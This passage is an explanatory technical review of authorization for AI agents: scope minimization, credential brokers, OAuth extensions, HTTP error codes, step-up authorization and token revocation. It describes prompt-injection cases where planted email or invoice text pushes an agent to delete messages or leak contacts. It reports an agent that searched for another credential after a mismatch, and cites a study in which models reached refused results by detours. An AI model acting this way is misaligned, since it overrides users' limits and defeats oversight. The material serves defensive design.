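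*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes the scopes from the agent's plan. The system sits between the agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. It has a list, taken from each service's documentation, of the scopes that permit each operation. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, and the system looks for the set of scopes that permits all of them and minimizes Σ c(s)·x(s), where c(s) is the number of operations scope s permits and x(s) is 1 if the set includes s and 0 if not.

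Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would be simpler, but it can permit more operations than necessary. Suppose scope a permits call A and two other operations, scope b permits call B and three others, and scope c permits A, B and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a and b, which together permit seven operations if none overlap. Scope c alone permits five. Such choices are common. For example, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorized through its scopes in more than one way.

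If the plan needs scopes that the user has not yet granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow them always, allow them for this session, allow them once, or refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests triggered a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could choose scopes in place of the solver. They had a model write requests for ten real applications, each of which had 32 to 247 operations, and gave five other models the planned calls and the list of scopes. The three commercial models, GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same scopes as the solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20% to 34%. For tasks that spanned several applications, GPT 5's scopes permitted 12% more operations than the solver's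 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's permitted 47% more. The commercial models rarely chose scopes that permitted too little, except for multi-step tasks in Outlook and its calendar, where the scope names are misleading because, for example, Mail.ReadWrite does not permit everything that Mail.Read permits.

These figures count the solver's answer as correct by definition, so they measure only how well models reproduce a formula. The formula is debatable because a task may have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this with tasks built from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, there were at least two sufficient grants that could not be made smaller and still suffice, and neither contained the other. The share for Google was 3.2%.

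One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Either of two scopes is sufficient. The first permits 286 operations, some of which change data. The second is read-only but permits 565 operations across 27 services. Under a rule that counts operations, as MiniScope's does, the agent would get the first scope, and so would have write access when it only has to read. A company worried about leaks might accept that, but one worried about deletions would not. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

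Models also choose poorly between such alternatives. Xu gave six frontier models a list of sufficient grants for each task, and they almost always picked one that was minimal in the formal sense. But in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, another grant on the list did at least as well on all four of Xu's risk measures, which included the number of operations that change data and the number of reachable services.

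MiniScope's scopes also depend on the agent's plan, so a manipulated plan can lead it to request permissions the user's task doesn't need. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope works out that this requires permission to delete. The attack fails only because the user sees the unexpected request and refuses it, and users may not always look closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) mentions a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Many of those approvals were probably right, but anyone who approves nearly everything may easily approve a bad request too.

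The solver is more dependable as an audit tool. Zhu and colleagues ran it on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six that requested more permissions than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested scopes that permitted 12 operations, but its functions needed only 5. The interface described the connector as read-only, although its scopes allowed it to change and delete events. A connector has a fixed list of functions, so this check doesn't depend on an agent's plan or a user's attention.

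### Matching the scope to the user's words

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that bases an agent's scopes on the user's request instead of the agent's plan. A trusted program records the request and passes it to the authorization server. When the agent requests scopes, a language model on the server assesses whether each scope's tool suits the task, and the token includes only the scopes that pass. If the agent adds an unrelated step to its plan, the server should therefore refuse the scope for that step, even if nobody asks the user.

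The researchers built a dataset, ASTRA, from 352 tools on 12 MCP servers. They had a model write tasks that needed one, two or three tools, and instructed it not to ask for the tools directly. For each task, they simulated requests for the right tools and for wrong ones. Most of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right ones, so they had similar purposes. The researchers also ran the matcher, which used GPT-4o, on a filtered part of Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks describe each step more explicitly.

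| Tools needed | ASTRA: needed tools refused | ASTRA: grants not needed | Toucan: needed tools refused | Toucan: grants not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Two | 18% | 11% | 12% | 21% |
| Three | 43% | 19% | 14% | 20% |

The "refused" columns give the share of correct requests that the matcher turned down, and the "not needed" columns give the share of its grants that were wrong. The "not needed" share depends on how many wrong requests the researchers included, so it would be lower for an agent that rarely asks for the wrong tool.

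Refusals are worse for a whole task than the table suggests, since one missing tool can stop the work. If the matcher grants each needed tool with a probability of 0.57 and its decisions are independent, it grants all the tools for a three-tool task with a probability of 0.57³, or about 19%, and wrongly refuses at least one about 81% of the time. El Helou and colleagues report a similar rate of wrongful refusal, 78%, when they combined the decisions on three-tool tasks. Many real tasks need more than three tools, and under the same assumptions their rate would be higher.

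A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but newer models still make both kinds of error. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) discusses tests of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial excess access and more errors when requests were incomplete or loosely worded. It also describes evidence that frontier models withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't.

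Permission checks fail partly because users' requests often don't state the limits of what an agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) examined the automatic permission checkers of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Given the original requests, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Of the 143 such actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output, so even a checker with a more capable model could not have found it there. When the researchers stated the rules and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke them.

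Someone therefore has to write the limits down. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that software translate the user's instructions into a structured permission policy, which a person can review before the agent starts. The translation may contain the same errors as El Helou's matcher, but the user has a chance to notice a missing limit. For recurring tasks, such as a monthly invoice check, a person could review the policy once and reuse it.

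### Brokers that keep the secret

An agent can leak even a well-chosen token by printing it in a log, saving it in a file or sending it to the wrong service. A credential broker is a program that holds the credential and makes calls on the agent's behalf. MiniScope uses such a broker. When a session starts, the agent receives a session token that is valid only at the broker. The agent attaches this token to each call, and the broker checks the call against the session's permissions. If they allow the call, the broker replaces the token with the user's real credential, forwards the call and returns the service's response to the agent, which never sees the real credential.

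A broker can also impose limits that the API doesn't support. PocketOS, for example, could have put its Railway token in a broker that forwarded requests to change domain names and refused volumeDelete. This would have worked only if the agent had no other way to get a Railway token. A broker that holds many users' credentials is an attractive target, because whoever breaks into it gets all of them.

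Another drawback of MiniScope's broker is that it calls the service with the user's own credential, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the user, and only the broker's log records the difference. A broker that obtains tokens through token exchange avoids this, because the token identifies both to the service.

An agent that never sees the secret can still ask the broker for something harmful that the permissions allow. Zhu and colleagues say that their system gives no guarantee against a permitted call with the wrong arguments. Permission to send Slack messages usually covers everyone in a workspace, so an agent that is allowed to post a summary to one channel can also post it to another. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports a pilot test in which an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. The agent's fixed scope restricted the action and the payee but not the number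 of payments, so it allowed both.

Since every call passes through a broker, it can count payments and refuse the second one. It can also tie an approval to one exact operation. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP design, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and the program that holds the credential carries out only a matching operation. This blocks arguments the user didn't approve, but it requires an approval for each operation, and a user who approves nearly every prompt may also approve a wrong payment.

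### Extending OAuth or replacing it

People who work on agent credentials disagree about whether to extend OAuth or adopt something new. South argues for extending it, because an agent that calls an API is a client like any other, and companies already have the servers, libraries and experience to manage OAuth clients. MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a revision of the standard. If each vendor invented its own identity system for agents, developers would have to integrate with every one, and each system would have its own weaknesses. South thinks OAuth works well when the user is present and the agent and services trust the same authority, as they do when they belong to a single organization.

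South also acknowledges that it works less well when agents cross company boundaries, continue after the user has left, serve several people at once or start other agents. Two drafts try to close some of these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the existing "act" field across different kinds of token and to indicate what type of actor it names. McGuinness notes that existing standards provide neither. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors through successive exchanges. It defines six variants that differ in how much of the chain they disclose, so companies would still have to agree on which to use.

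Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth is the wrong basis for delegation between agents. A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, so they can't reflect later changes, and an agent might take actions that nobody listed in a scope. A chain of agents also needs several nested tokens. They instead record each delegation as a link in a graph of users, agents and resources, with conditions such as "only inside the company network". The authorization system follows the links and evaluates the conditions at every call. The call must also satisfy the company's existing rules.

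An API doesn't have to decide from the token alone, which weakens the argument from fixed contents. It can use an OAuth token to establish who is acting for whom, then check current rules, including a graph like Ibrahim and Li's. Their design would therefore work at least as well alongside OAuth as in place of it. They have a stronger case on chains of delegation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* holds that a delegated action is legitimate only if someone can trace it back to the person who first granted the authority. Under RFC 8693, a token can record that path, but the API is not to use the earlier actors in its decision. To refuse calls that passed through an untrusted agent, a service needs a rule beyond that standard, either in a new OAuth profile or in a separate system.

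In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose replacing OAuth's broad scopes with a model in which submitting a task authorizes only the operations it implies, such as sending $100 to Bob. OAuth's structured authorization details can already express that payment, so the format is not the main obstacle. Under either approach, software has to infer from the user's words which operations the task implies. El Helou and colleagues' matcher for this step wrongly refused 1% of the needed tools on ASTRA's single-tool tasks, but 43% on its three-tool tasks.

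## Errors an agent can act on, and requests for more permission

A narrow token will sometimes lack a permission that the agent needs for its task, so the API will reject a call that the user would have allowed. The agent's next step depends largely on how it interprets the error. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential mismatch, treated it as an obstacle and searched for another credential.

An error can be a refusal, meaning the caller isn't allowed to perform the action, or a fault, meaning a permitted action failed for a technical reason, such as an overloaded server. After a fault, it often makes sense to try again or find another way. The agent should stop after a refusal unless someone with authority over the decision changes it.

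An agent depends on error text more than a developer does. As Pinecone, a database company, points out, it can't ask a colleague in the middle of a task, so it has to guess whatever the response leaves out. Pinecone gave Claude Sonnet 5 an API key but no documentation, and asked it to store some documents and find the most relevant one. All three runs succeeded. The agent that called the API directly needed three turns, or round trips through the model, to make its first successful call. The other two used Pinecone's Python library and spent nearly half their turns trying to work out how to call it from errors that gave them little information. One of them eventually read the library's source code. Three runs of one model are only a rough check.

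### What 401 and 403 mean

HTTP, the protocol that most web APIs use, gives every response a numeric status code. A 401 means that the request lacks valid credentials, and a 403 means that the server understood the request but refuses to carry it out. Each can have several causes, so *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), usually known as RFC 6750, defines more precise error codes for bearer tokens, which the server sends in a response header called WWW-Authenticate. The samples below are for the invoice service from the previous section.

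If the agent sends no token, the service responds:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer realm="invoices"
```

The response contains no error code, because the standard advises servers not to give error information to a caller that hasn't tried to authenticate. If the agent sends an expired token, the response does include one:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer realm="invoices",
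  error="invalid_token",
  error_description="Token expired at 14:10"
```

The code "invalid_token" covers expired, revoked and malformed tokens, and in each case the client may request a new token and try again. Only the error description, an optional text for developers, can show whether a token expired or was revoked. The difference matters because expiry is routine, but revocation may mean that the account holder wants the agent to stop. An agent that can't tell which happened can safely ask the authorization server for a new token once. If the server refuses, the agent should tell the user and not look for another credential. After a revocation, this stops the agent only if the account holder has also cancelled its right to renew its token.

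If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the service returns a 403:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer realm="invoices",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="invoices.write"
```

The scope field lists what the call requires, so the client can request exactly that. But the field is optional, and without it the agent has to consult the documentation or guess.

A program that looks only at the status code can easily choose the wrong action. A new token with more scope helps after a 403 with the error "insufficient_scope", but for most other 403 responses, MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, is right that authenticating again makes no difference.

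More scope doesn't help if the token's owner lacks the necessary role. Okta, which sells identity software, documents a case in which its API refuses a call with correctly scoped credentials because the user or application behind the token lacks an administrator role. An agent that responded by requesting more scope would bother the user unnecessarily and might end up with a broader token that still can't make the call.

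### A standard format for the details

*Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, usually known as RFC 9457, defines a JSON format for explaining an error in the body of a response. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, specify five standard fields and let each API add its own. An invoice service might return this when an agent tries to change a locked invoice:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
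Content-Type: application/problem+json

{
  "type": "https://invoices.example/problems/locked",
  "title": "Locked invoices cannot be changed",
  "status": 403,
  "detail": "Ana's manager locked invoice 1042 on 30 November.",
  "instance": "/errors/7f3a",
  "final": true
}
```

The "type" field is an address that identifies the kind of problem, and programs should base their decisions on it. The "title" summarizes that kind of problem and stays the same for every occurrence. The "detail" explains the particular occurrence, and "instance" gives it an identifier that a user can quote to support staff. The "status" field repeats the HTTP status code in case software along the way changes the original. The "final" field is an invented extension.

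Programs should not extract information from the "detail" field, since the API's developers may reword it at any time. A language model will read it anyway, which is useful when nothing else explains the error. But the program running the model needs fields with fixed meanings to decide whether to retry or ask the user.

The standard doesn't supply many of those meanings. It has no field for whether a retry could work or whether a refusal is final, and it requires clients to ignore extensions they don't recognize. A program written for one API will therefore ignore another API's "final" field. An agent whose write is refused with a 403 often can't tell whether the cause is the token's scope, the owner's role or a rule that applies to everyone. Nottingham and colleagues nevertheless consider a special type for "write access disallowed" probably unnecessary, because they regard a 403 in response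 to an attempted write as self-explanatory.

### From cause to action

RFC 9110, the main HTTP standard, recommends that a server explain each error in the 400 range and indicate whether the condition is temporary or permanent (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022, *4xx Client Error*). This is part of what an agent needs. The table shows what the agent's program should do in five common cases.

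| Cause | Typical response | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Credential missing | 401 without an error code | Attach the credential issued for this service, or ask the user to sign in |
| Credential expired or revoked | 401, "invalid_token" | Request a new token once; if that fails, tell the user |
| Scope lacking | 403, "insufficient_scope" | Ask the user for the listed scope, then repeat the call |
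| Action forbidden | 403 with another code or none | Stop and report the refusal |
| Rate limit reached | 429, often with a waiting time | Wait, then retry a limited number of times |

Pinecone distinguishes a missing credential from a rejected one because they need different fixes, and reports that agents have lost whole sessions when an API didn't distinguish them. If a program didn't attach its key, creating a new one doesn't solve the problem and leaves an extra credential in use. Attaching the same key again doesn't help if the service has rejected it.

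The order of the server's checks can also hide the real cause. Suppose a request has a badly formatted date and a token without the right scope. If the server reports only the date, the agent fixes it and then gets the second error. Pinecone returns either the error most useful to the caller first or both errors. Errors may also come from the gateway, the login system or the service itself, and if each has its own wording, the same failure can be harder to understand on some routes than on others. Pinecone sends all its public error messages through a single component.

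### Listing the missing permissions

Supabase made its scoped tokens available to everyone on 6 October, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), a trade-press report, reports that when a token lacks permissions for a call to the Management API, the 403 response lists them in an array named `missing_permissions`.

An error that lists every missing permission saves the most work when a call needs several. Supabase's permission table shows that reading a project's configuration requires eight permissions. Nobody can edit the scope of an existing token, so if a token had none of the eight and the server reported them one at a time, the user would have to create eight new tokens in succession. If the server listed all eight at once, the user would only have to create one.

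But the list can only be as precise as the permissions themselves. If a permission is too broad, a user who grants exactly what the error lists still gives the agent more access than the task requires.

### Categories and retry fields at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between visitors and its customers' websites, so its own errors reach many agents. Until 2026, an agent that triggered one usually received a web page designed for a browser. Cloudflare now returns JSON in the RFC 9457 format, or the same information as Markdown text, when an agent requests it. This is part of the response to a client that has sent too many requests:

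```json
{
  "status": 429,
  "error_category": "rate_limit",
  "retryable": true,
  "retry_after": 30,
  "owner_action_required": false
}
```

The agent can act on these fields without interpreting prose. If "retryable" is true, it waits the number of seconds in "retry_after" and tries again. If "owner_action_required" is true, it stops and reports the problem, because only the website's owner can fix it. If both are false, it gives up. For rate limits, the response also includes advice to double the wait after each further failure and stop after five retries. An agent that starts at 30 seconds and uses all five retries waits 15.5 minutes in total.

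Cloudflare sorted its first set of errors into ten categories. One covers deliberate blocks, such as a firewall rule or a ban on visitors from a country, which the agent should not retry. Others cover legal restrictions, faulty website configuration and unsupported requests. Cloudflare later extended the format to ten server errors, with categories that show who is responsible. The agent can retry if the website's server is unreachable, but should not if the server's encryption certificate is invalid. A retry may still be harmful when a connection fails after the server has carried out the request, so an agent can safely follow "retryable" only for calls that have no further effect when repeated.

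The new format is also much shorter. Cloudflare measured the rate-limit error at 14,252 tokens as a web page and 256 as JSON. These tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, not access tokens. Most APIs would see a much smaller reduction, because they already return errors as short JSON. They would benefit more from the fields with fixed meanings. An agent gets the short version only if its program explicitly asks for JSON or Markdown. Many programs send a header that accepts any format, and they still get the web page.

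### Asking for more scope during a task

When an API refuses a call for lack of scope, the client can obtain a token with more scope and try again. This is called step-up authorization. The authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes it in four steps:

1. The server responds with a 403, the code "insufficient_scope" and the scopes that the operation needs.
2. The client combines these scopes with all the scopes it requested earlier.
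3. It starts a new authorization for the combined set, and the user approves or declines.
4. It repeats the original call with the new token. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

The server should list every scope the operation needs in a single response, for the same reason as at Supabase. The client should track its attempts so that it doesn't repeatedly ask the user about the same operation.

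The specification leaves the third step largely to the authorization server, which involves the user only "if necessary". If a company's server issues a broader token without asking anyone, the refusal only delays the agent briefly. Some agents run without a user, under their own credentials, and MCP allows them to attempt the step-up or give up immediately. Giving up is usually safer, because nobody is there to judge whether the task justifies more access.

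Step-up authorization works best when the client starts with few permissions. If the server's first response doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. MCP intends this list to contain only the minimum needed for basic functions. If a server publishes all its scopes there, every new client gets full access at the start and never needs to request more.

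### How the token grows

Suppose one MCP server offers tools for Ana's invoices, contacts and email. Her agent checks last month's invoices and asks for more scope as needed.

| Step | What the agent does | Scope it needs | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoices | invoices.read | invoices.read |
| 2 | Looks up a supplier's address | contacts.read | invoices.read, contacts.read |
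| 3 | Asks the supplier about an amount | mail.send | invoices.read, contacts.read, mail.send |
| 4 | Corrects the invoice | invoices.write | all four |

If S(n) is the set of scopes after step n and C(n) is the set that the server asked for, then S(n) = S(n-1) ∪ C(n). This rule never removes a scope. When the agent returns to reading invoices, its token also lets it change them, read Ana's contacts and send email. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to email those contacts to a stranger, the agent can now carry it out, which the token from step 1 would not have allowed.

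Requesting the union of the scopes the client already has and the new one avoids repeated prompts. Suppose the client requested only the latest scope each time, and the agent had to read and then correct ten invoices in turn. Starting with a token for reading, it would need one new token for the first correction and two for each of the other nine invoices, which makes 19 prompts. With the union, it needs one. Users who already approve nearly everything are unlikely to read the nineteenth prompt carefully, so the extra prompts would add little safety.

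A client can avoid both problems by keeping its old tokens alongside a new, more powerful one and choosing the right token for each call, as *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) describes. Ana would still see four prompts, but the token for correcting invoices could expire after a few minutes while the one for reading lasted all day. The agent could still misuse the powerful token before it expired. For most tasks, a sensible compromise would be to let scopes for reading accumulate and to use separate, short-lived tokens for changing data or sending messages.

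The union can also include scopes that the user declined, because MCP's instructions are to include the scopes the client previously requested. A client that follows them literally will ask for a declined scope again at the next step-up. It would be better to combine the newly needed scopes with only those the user granted.

### An endless loop in an official client

The union rule became part of MCP after a test showed what happens without it. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes how WunderGraph, which makes API software, ran an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library against its own server. One tool on the server listed employees and required employees:read, and another updated an employee's mood and required employees:write.

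The client connected with the read scope and listed the employees. When it tried to update a mood, the server returned a 403 that named the write scope. The client then requested a token with only the write scope and lost the read scope. The next request that needed the read scope failed, so the client requested a token with only that scope and lost the write scope. This loop never ended, and the browser kept opening new authorization windows.

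The library had a small bug that replaced the client's existing scopes with those in the error instead of combining the two sets. The specification at the time was partly responsible, because it called for servers to include the client's existing scopes in the error. WunderGraph's server instead followed RFC 6750, which defines the field as the scopes needed for the requested resource. Soormally argued that the client should combine the sets, since it already has a record of its own scopes and the server can supply what each operation requires. MCP now makes the client responsible for this. WunderGraph also added an option that makes its server include the existing scopes, for clients that don't yet follow the rule.

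A limit on retries would have stopped the loop even with the faulty assignment. The agent still could not have finished its work, but the user would have seen one clear failure instead of repeated, identical requests for consent.

### Proof that a person is present

Sometimes a token has enough scope, but the API needs to know that the user is still there. Bertocci and Campbell's standard, known as RFC 9470, covers this case. Their example is a shop whose API requires a stronger or more recent sign-in for expensive purchases. The response might look like this:

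```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300"
```

The "max_age" field requires the user to have actively signed in within the last 300 seconds. A second field, "acr_values", can specify which sign-in methods the API accepts. The client sends the user to the authorization server with these requirements. After the user signs in again, the server issues a token that records when and how the user signed in. The API checks that record when the client repeats the call.

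A program that treats every 401 as an expired token will fail here. It will use its refresh token to get a new access token without involving the user, but this doesn't update the recorded sign-in time, so the API will reject the new token for the same reason as the old one.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article by a company that sells login software, explains why the difference between a user's permission and a user's presence matters more for agents. A scope that a user granted this morning is still valid tonight, when the user may have gone home. An agent may work for days under one sign-in, then delete a production database with a permission that the user granted for something else. When an API needs to confirm that the user is present, granting more scope would be the wrong response, because it would give the agent more power at a time when nobody may be watching.

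MCP's step-up flow handles only requests for more scopes. Its authorization specification doesn't include the codes and fields from RFC 9470, so an MCP server has no standard way to request a fresh sign-in. For now, WorkOS recommends a separate approval page. The server pauses the call and sends the user to the page to sign in again and approve one exact operation with its arguments. The approval works once and expires quickly. The server also has to check that the person who opens the page is the user identified by the token. Otherwise, an attacker could send the link to someone else and get that person to approve the operation.

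This is close to what Crane requested after the PocketOS deletion, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. It works only if the sign-in requires something out of the agent's reach, such as a physical security key. An agent that controls the user's browser and can use saved passwords could complete an ordinary sign-in. Even when the user signs in personally, which shows they were present, they may not have read what they approved.

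### Who decides after a refusal

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) treats refusals as a normal part of an agent's work, since the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. Its prototype checks each call against the permissions the user has granted, which can be as specific as read access to a calendar for one month.

When the prototype refuses a call, it calculates which permission the agent lacks and shows it to the user on a dashboard. For example, if an agent has permission to read a calendar for January and tries to read from 1 January to 15 February, it lacks permission for the first 15 days of February. But the developer of the calendar application decides how finely to divide permissions. If the smallest unit is a month, the dashboard will suggest all of February.

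The prototype has four modes for handling a refused call:

- In Ask mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- In Skip mode, it proposes a way to avoid the protected resource or asks the user how to continue.
- In Infer mode, a language model drafts the permission, and the user approves or rejects it.
- In YOLO mode, short for "you only live once", a language model drafts the permission and the system grants it without asking.

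Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, if the user creates the permissions by hand. Infer is more convenient, but someone could manipulate the model that drafts the permission, and a tired user might approve the result. Sharma and Grossman describe YOLO as "not secure at all" apart from the log it keeps.

Automatic granting defeats the permission check because the agent's own attempts determine what it may do. The system allows a call if the agent has every permission the call needs. In YOLO mode, the system responds to a refusal by granting those permissions, and the agent tries again until it succeeds. Any call therefore eventually passes, whether it reads a calendar or deletes it, and by the end of the task the agent has permission for everything it tried to do. The log may still be useful in an experiment, for example to find out which permissions a task needs, as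 long as the agent works on test data. An authorization server that approves every step-up request without asking anyone creates the same problem in a live system.

### What errors reveal to attackers

A detailed error can help an attacker as well as an agent. If an API returns "no such invoice" for one number and "access denied" for another, anyone can find out which invoices exist by trying numbers. Nottingham and colleagues also warn against exposing the software's internals, such as the list of function calls that led to a crash.

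Pinecone gives precise errors only to callers who are allowed to access the resource. Everyone else gets the same uninformative error as before, so attackers without access learn nothing new from the improved errors. RFC 6750 similarly withholds error codes from callers who haven't presented a token. This approach doesn't protect against someone with a stolen token, who gets the same precise errors as its owner, but that person could also discover what the token allows by making calls.

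A server that doesn't want to acknowledge that a resource exists can return 404, which normally means "not found", instead of 403, an option MDN lists. This works against attackers but can mislead an honest agent. If the agent concludes that Ana's invoice was never created, it may create a second one.

An API can hide a resource and still give the agent a clear error code. *Insufficient Permissions*, a page in the documentation of the workplace search company Glean, defines one code for several causes. The token may lack a scope, the user may not have access, or the service may be hiding the resource. The page lists separate steps for the developer and for an administrator. An agent that receives this code knows that it has a permission problem and whom to ask, but not whether the resource exists. This requires the server to return identical responses for a hidden resource and for one that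 doesn't exist. If the server returns a 404, it could use a problem type that means "does not exist or is not available to you", so that the agent doesn't assume the resource is absent.

### Refusals without alternatives

Pinecone wants every error to include a fix, as a concrete next step or a link to documentation. This works well for faults and for mistakes in a request, such as asking for too many results at once, but it can backfire with refusals. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that attaching recovery advice to a refusal makes many models more likely to reach the refused result anyway. An API should therefore mark a refusal as final in a machine-readable field and not suggest an alternative.

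Existing designs follow this only in part. Cloudflare tells agents not to retry after a deliberate block and to contact the website's owner, which leaves the decision with a person. But it also says in its announcement that a workflow can "choose an alternate path" after a geographic block. In the main example in RFC 9457, a purchase is refused for lack of credit, and the response includes links for adding more. That helps a customer who ran out of money by accident. If Ana had kept the balance low to limit her agent's spending, the same links would point the agent to a way of removing her limit. AC4A's Skip mode has a similar weakness, because an agent should work around a protected resource only if doing so doesn't lead to the result the user withheld.

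A refusal can give the reason, an identifier for the occurrence and the person who could change the decision. An "insufficient_scope" error should also name the missing scope, because someone other than the agent must approve it. If the user declines, the agent's program should not request that scope again for the same task.

The mark helps only if the tool layer passes it to the agent's program. Even then, it doesn't prevent anything by itself, so the API still has to refuse every other operation that would produce the same result.

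## Revoking and replacing credentials

Revoking a credential cancels it before it expires, but this stops an agent only once the API's servers start rejecting the credential. How soon they do depends largely on how they check that credentials are valid.

### Three ways to test a token

An API can look up the token on every request. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a standard way to do this, usually known as RFC 7662. When Ana's agent calls the invoice service, the service sends the agent's token to the authorization server. It also sends a credential of its own, so that strangers can't use the lookup to test guessed tokens. The authorization server might reply:

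```json
{
  "active": true,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796479800
}
```

If Ana has revoked the token, the reply contains only `"active": false`. The standard advises against giving a reason, so the invoice service often can't tell the agent whether the token expired or someone revoked it.

These lookups add a round trip to every call and make the API depend on the authorization server. If that server is down, the API has to refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. The API can make fewer lookups by caching each reply for a short time, which Richer allows, but then it may act on an outdated reply. If the API runs on several servers with separate caches, one may refuse a revoked token while another still accepts it.

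A signed token doesn't need a lookup because the API checks only its signature and expiry time. Revoking the token changes neither, so the API still accepts it until it expires. The table compares the three methods for an agent that makes 5 calls a second for an hour to an API on a single server.

| Test | Lookups in the hour | How long a revoked token may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup on every request | 18,000 | Until the authorization server updates its record |
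| Lookup cached for 60 seconds | 60 | Up to 60 seconds longer than that |
| Signed token that lasts an hour | None | Up to an hour |

An API can combine these methods, because a server can also look up a signed token. The invoice service could accept the signature alone when an agent reads an invoice, but do a fresh lookup before deleting an invoice or making a payment. Most calls would stay fast, and revocation would quickly stop the most harmful ones.

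Amazon's cloud service, AWS, separates a credential's validity from its permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke a temporary credential before it expires, but AWS evaluates the credential's permissions each time someone uses it. An administrator can therefore leave the credential valid and remove everything it permits. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that does this for every credential issued before a chosen time:

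```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T14:00:00Z"}
  }
}
```

An administrator can apply the rule without knowing which credentials exist, which helps when an agent may have obtained several. But the rule also cuts off legitimate users of the same role, who have to start new sessions.

### What the revocation endpoint cancels

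Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define how a client asks an authorization server to cancel a token. Their standard is usually known as RFC 7009. The client sends the token to a revocation endpoint, together with its own credentials:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
Authorization: Basic <client credentials>
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

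token=45ghiukl&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The server checks the client's credentials, confirms that it issued the token to this client, revokes the token and returns status 200. It also returns 200 if the token was already invalid, since the purpose of the request has been met. If the server returns 503 (temporarily unavailable), the client must treat the token as still existing and may retry later.

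The endpoint is mainly for cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the standard is not generally meant to counter theft. An agent's program can use the endpoint to cancel its tokens at the end of each task, so no working token remains in a file for another agent to find. An account holder who wants to stop someone else's program usually can't use the endpoint, because it requires that program's credentials. They need a page like the one Hutchings and colleagues describe at Cloudflare, which lists connected applications with their permissions and lets the user cancel each one's access.

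Revoking a refresh token keeps the client from renewing its access, but it may not stop an agent immediately. The client presents the refresh token only to the authorization server, which can check its own records. The API receives the access token, and if that token is signed and the API doesn't check whether it has been revoked, it works until it expires. RFC 7009 requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that supports both should revoke all access tokens from the same approval when it revokes the refresh token.

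Cancelling only the access token can also fail to stop an agent, because the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's program can use it to get a new access token. The account holder should cancel the whole approval and assume that the last access token works until it expires.

### Calculating the exposure

The time during which someone can misuse a credential has three parts:

exposure time = time to notice + time to act + propagation delay

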